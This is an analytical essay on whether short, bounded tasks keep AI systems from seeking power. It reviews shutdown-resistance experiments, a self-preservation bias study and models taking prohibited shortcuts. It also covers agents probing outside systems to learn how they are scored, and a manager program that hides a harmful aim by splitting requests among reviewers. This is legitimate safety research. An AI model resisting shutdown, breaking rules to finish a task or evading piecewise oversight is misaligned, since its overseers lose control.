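*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes MIRI's side. It argues that engineers can't make AI systems docile just by wishing it, and that training them to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. To finish a short task, o1 took a step that its developers hadn't planned for. This is evidence that a system given a bounded task may still use unexpected methods, but not that it has a goal that outlasts the task.

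### Splitting a long project into short pieces

If long tasks are the problem, people could divide them into short pieces and grade each piece when it is delivered. The critic in the stadium dispute proposed something similar, with an AI project manager assembling an AI legal team, an AI construction team and so on, each already proven on many smaller projects. Since every team would be doing familiar work, the critic thought unexpected goals were unlikely to arise.

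Splitting a project has a drawback even when every piece is good. Suppose the umbrella shop opens a second branch, and one AI system picks the site while another designs the shopfront.

| Site | Plain shopfront | Large window |
|---|---|---|
| Back street | £20,000 | £12,000 |
| Corner | £15,000 | £40,000 |

The figures are yearly profits. If the owner grades sites on the assumption of a plain shopfront, the first system picks the back street. The second system, given a back street, correctly picks the plain shopfront. Both systems get top marks, but the shop makes half what it could have. To avoid this, someone has to see that the two choices depend on each other and grade them as a pair.

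Small errors also add up. If a project has 50 pieces and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. If a reviewer finds and fixes nine out of ten errors, that chance rises to 90%. But the project has to wait for 50 reviews, which is the delay Branwen expected companies to avoid by removing the reviewer.

Somebody also has to divide the project into pieces and decide what to do if a builder goes bankrupt halfway through. The owner could do this herself, giving each AI system a short order. She would supply the long-term aim, much as the overseer does in MONA, and would have to understand the project well enough to write the orders. A reader of the stadium argument thought this would fail for tasks that nobody knows how to do, because the AI systems would have to create further systems as needed, and people would end up with a large mass of systems they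 didn't understand.

The other option is a manager program that writes the orders, collects the results and decides what to order next. Suppose it ranks possible orders by their predicted effect on the branch's profit over ten years. The systems that carry out the orders may all have short, output-directed objectives, and the manager may only write text. But if the builder goes bankrupt, the manager orders a search for a new one, and if a rival opens next door, it orders a plan for dealing with the rival. The combined system keeps steering towards ten years of profit, so it is an agent with a world-directed objective. Tallinn described such a "master program" to Karnofsky in 2011. Carlsmith thinks that building an agent from separate parts may make it safer, but that his conditions for power-seeking still apply to the agent as a whole.

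Dividing the work this way may be safer because only the manager has the long-term aim. People can read the manager's orders and stop the project between pieces. A system that drafts a lease gains nothing by preventing this, because its grade doesn't depend on whether the branch opens. The manager may gain by preventing it, but it would need the other systems' help.

It could get that help without any of them noticing. If the manager wanted to ruin the rival, it might ask one system for a list of the rival's suppliers, a second for a summary of their contracts and a third for a letter offering them better terms if they stop delivering elsewhere. Each request is fairly ordinary, and a reviewer who sees only one would probably approve it. Splitting the work into short pieces makes each output easier to check but obscures the purpose, so at least one reviewer has to look at the whole series.

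Training can also undo the separation. If developers grade a lease by reading it, the reward for the system that drafted it does not depend on later events. Suppose they instead reward every system that worked on the branch according to the branch's profit after a year. This would help with the mismatched site and shopfront, because both systems would be rewarded for a combination that works. But the system that drafts the lease would also be rewarded for anything else that raised the profit, including a clause that stops the owner from closing the branch.

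## Whether trained models stay within a bounded task

A developer can give a model a ten-minute task and, in training, reward it only for what it does in those ten minutes. Neither step ensures that the model's own goal is limited to those ten minutes. Suppose a company trains the umbrella shop's program in a simulation where each run lasts one day and the reward is that day's sales. The program could learn to aim for sales today or for sales in general. Both aims can earn the same reward, because each run ends after one day. In a real shop they differ, because a program that aims for sales in general can use next year's stock and the rival's premises to make more sales.

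### Whether a small goal grows

Ngo expected goals to grow in this way. In his 2020 report, he pointed out that evolution hardly ever favoured people for caring about events several centuries away, yet some people now do. He thought that a goal is built from the system's own concepts and applies wherever those concepts apply. If developers always reward an agent for gathering resources in a small simulated world, it may learn to pursue as many resources as possible, and the real world contains far more of them than the simulation.

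The same report gives a reason to expect the limits to hold. Ngo argued that goal-directed agency is a set of abilities that a system develops only if training selects for them. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for AI, and vice versa. An AI might therefore learn scientific research more easily than anything like human ambition, and one trained mainly to answer questions might never learn to plan for the long term.

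These arguments are compatible because one is about abilities and the other is about aims. A system may need a lot of practice to plan a year ahead, but once it can, it might start to care about next year without further practice.

Training selects against a long-term aim only if the aim reduces reward. In the simulation, a program that saved umbrellas for tomorrow would sell fewer today, so training would discourage saving. But a program that could predict that the run would end at closing time would save nothing, whatever its aim, so training would not select against a long-term aim.

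*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a worse case. A model with a broadly-scoped, misaligned goal might behave as its supervisors want while it expects them to penalise anything else. It would earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goal behind its good behaviour. This is a prediction about very capable systems. If it is right, good behaviour on short tasks is weak evidence that a model's goals are short-term.

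### A theorem about trained agents

The earlier theorems on power-seeking covered all possible reward functions, including many that training would rule out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only those that training leaves open. Because Turner had warned against treating the training reward as the trained agent's goal, they assumed only that the agent learns some goal that fits its training. They call the set of such goals the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" belong to the set if the coin was always at the end during training.

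They then imagine the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go somewhere else. Shutting down gives a reward once, while some other states give one every time the agent returns to them.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for shutting down and 1 for every step it spends in a certain room, which adds up to 5 at a discount rate of 0.8. The agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, it gets 1 for shutting down and a total of 50 for staying in the room, so it stays on. The agent never saw the room or the shutdown state in training, so both reward functions fit its training equally well. With three such rooms, every goal that leads to shutdown has at least three counterparts that lead to staying on, so at most a quarter of the goals in the set can lead to shutdown. With n rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead to staying on.

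The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.
- The discount rate is high.

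The last assumption matters most for a bounded task. A room counts towards n only if the agent's visits to it, after discounting, add up to more than one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room that takes 10 steps longer to reach than shutdown is worth about 3.5 visits. A room that takes 30 steps longer is worth about 0.4, so it doesn't count. With a shorter horizon, fewer rooms count, which weakens the result. But the theorem takes the horizon as given, so it can't be used to predict whether an agent trained on short tasks will end up with a long one.

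Thorstad rejects the assumption that training picks a goal at random. He imagines finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. He has never been in this situation, but he would leave the snake because he has learned that stealing is wrong. Under the random-goal assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal the albino one as to leave it. Thorstad points out that current models apply what they have learned to new cases much more reliably than that.

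He is right that the n/(n + 1) figure is not a realistic probability. However, generalising from training doesn't guarantee that a system learns the intended lesson. The CoinRun agent generalised consistently from its training, but it had learned to run to the right.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known experiments on language models, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

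These rates are some evidence that a bounded task doesn't keep a model harmless, since a maths quiz is about as bounded as a task can be. However, the researchers had told the models to finish the quiz and, in this version, had not told them to accept being shut down. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

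Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025) examined the cause in a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down, so a run in which it first tried to save its work did not count as compliant.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
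|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the quiz, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the version with 84% compliance, whenever the model didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the quiz or not losing its progress. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the original setup had given the models conflicting instructions and was little evidence of a drive to survive. One of the Palisade researchers later agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task.

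BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication from December 2025, tested o4-mini 100 times per condition. The model interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of runs with one of Palisade's prompts (Palisade had reported 23%) and in none with Google DeepMind's wording. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

The last row of the table is the most informative about bounded tasks. In the other versions, the shutdown came before the task was over, so even a model whose only goal was the quiz had a reason to avoid the shutdown. Once the model had submitted its answers, that reason was gone, and it complied every time, as we would expect if its goal ended with the quiz. But a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a direct instruction that conflicted with nothing else, so the result is not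 proof.

One reader thought Google DeepMind's post missed the point because the models had still inferred that staying on would help with their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and had only given more weight to explicit instructions. The reader doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful step that might help a model with its task.

One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following fully explained the results. The reader answered that the difference hardly matters, because a model that works out in every session that staying on is useful is as dangerous as one that always values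 staying on.

The difference matters if the sessions are short. A model that rediscovers the value of staying on during a ten-minute quiz has a reason to stay on for those ten minutes, but not to spend them preparing for next year. The reader's argument holds for models whose task in each session is large or long. For short tasks, the danger is a harmful step that helps the model before the session ends.

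### Choosing between itself and a replacement

A model that obeys every shutdown instruction might still show a general preference for staying in use in the advice it gives. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by asking 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. They measured how often a model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system but recommended the upgrade when playing the replacement.

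The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. Models that reasoned at length before answering usually had lower rates than the same or closely related models that did not. Qwen3-8B's rate, for example, was 42% with reasoning and 86% without.

The term "self-preservation" overstates this behaviour. A model that argues for whichever system it is playing would get a high score, and the replacement isn't yet running, so it has nothing to preserve. The models also only gave advice and did nothing to stop the upgrade. A more useful finding is that results can differ widely between neighbouring versions of a model, with a rate of 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.2.

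The 2025 shutdown rates may not apply to the models that have followed o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, with shutdown requests during coding work. It uses six requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks and recorded sessions, so its results depend much less on a single wording than Palisade's did. In 100 of the 150, the model responds to a recorded history and no software carries out its commands, so those trials measure its immediate response, not whether it would keep resisting.

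### Whether reinforcement learning adds to the problem

If models learn to seek power as a means to other goals, reinforcement learning is a likely cause, because it directly rewards results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as maths and coding.

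Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark. The prompts describe situations where an AI system might, for example, deceive people, evade shutdown or replicate itself. GPT-4o then classified each answer by whether it showed this kind of behaviour.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 (25%) |
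| After preference training | 29 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| Final model | 9 (12%) |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end.

The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for a rise during reinforcement learning. Most of the increase had happened by the end of preference training, and the further rise to the peak was only six prompts. At that peak, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on just 55% of the answers, compared with 88% for the final model. Even the fall may be partly an artefact of cutting off every answer at 1,024 tokens. If training lengthened the model's reasoning, some later answers may have ended before they reached a plan.

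Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training gives a model little reason to seek power, because it rewards only a correct answer to the given problem. This fits the earlier argument about theorem provers, since money doesn't make a wrong answer right. The same explanation limits what we can infer about training that rewards results in the world, such as a year's profit. A model might also become less likely to write down reasoning about seeking power but no less likely to act on it.

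### Shortcuts in ordinary work

The prompts in InstrumentalEval often hint at the behaviour they test for. One includes a request for any steps that people might not immediately notice. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid such hints. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the written rules usually prohibited. They ran every task under eight conditions, three times per model, and checked the state of the computer afterwards to see what the model had done.

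The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The counts below, each out of 210 runs, differ a lot between conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules prohibit it, and the official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow it, and it helps with the task | 17 |
| Rules allow it, but it doesn't help | 1 |
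| Rules prohibit it, and the official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

The difference between 17 and 1 is good evidence that models took the shortcut because it was useful, since the rules allowed it in both conditions. Blocking the official procedure had a large effect, while stressing the importance of the task had none. The researchers confirmed 83 of the 86 cases from the models' records, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official procedure first. This looks more like determination to finish the task than a plan to gain power.

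The rate of shortcuts also differed between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had 168 runs and never took the shortcut. When a budget task was impossible within the rules, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and together accounted for two-thirds of all cases.

A small follow-up repeated three blocked tasks with these two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. In Google DeepMind's shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied fully when given clear instructions. That result, like the alarming rates from 2025, may not apply to newer models in other kinds of work.

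### An aim that ends with the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted on outside systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

If that explanation is right, a system can have reasons to act on the world even when its aim is confined to a single test. The agents' score would be final when the evaluation ended, and nothing in the outside world counted towards it directly. But information about the scorer could help them raise it, and they looked for that information outside the test. Phoning customers could similarly help the shop's program estimate last year's sales. A deadline doesn't remove this reason to act if the agents can get the information in time. To remove it,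 the developers would have to cut off access to the outside system or use a standard that such information couldn't help anyone exploit.

The incident is weaker evidence about what the agents would want after the test. The shutdown experiments don't settle this either, because models with very different aims could behave the same way in them. Suppose one model aims only to submit its answers to the quiz, another to solve as many maths problems as possible over the coming years, and a third to stay switched on for its own sake. All three have a reason to interfere with a shutdown halfway through the quiz, but only the second and third have a reason to interfere with one after it.

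Even then, all three would comply if they prioritized explicit instructions over their other aims, and they might comply if they treated the shutdown as fake. In Google DeepMind's first version of the quiz, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of its non-compliant runs. A test that lasts a few minutes also gives a model little opportunity to act on an aim that would take months.

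To learn about a model's horizon, researchers would need to make it choose between a better result now and an advantage after its score is final, without telling it which to prefer. The umbrella program could face this choice an hour before closing, when it has ten umbrellas left and a customer wants them all. A storm is forecast for tomorrow, when another program takes over. A program that aims only for today's sales will sell all ten. If the umbrella program holds some back, it is probably also aiming for tomorrow's sales, which its developers never intended.
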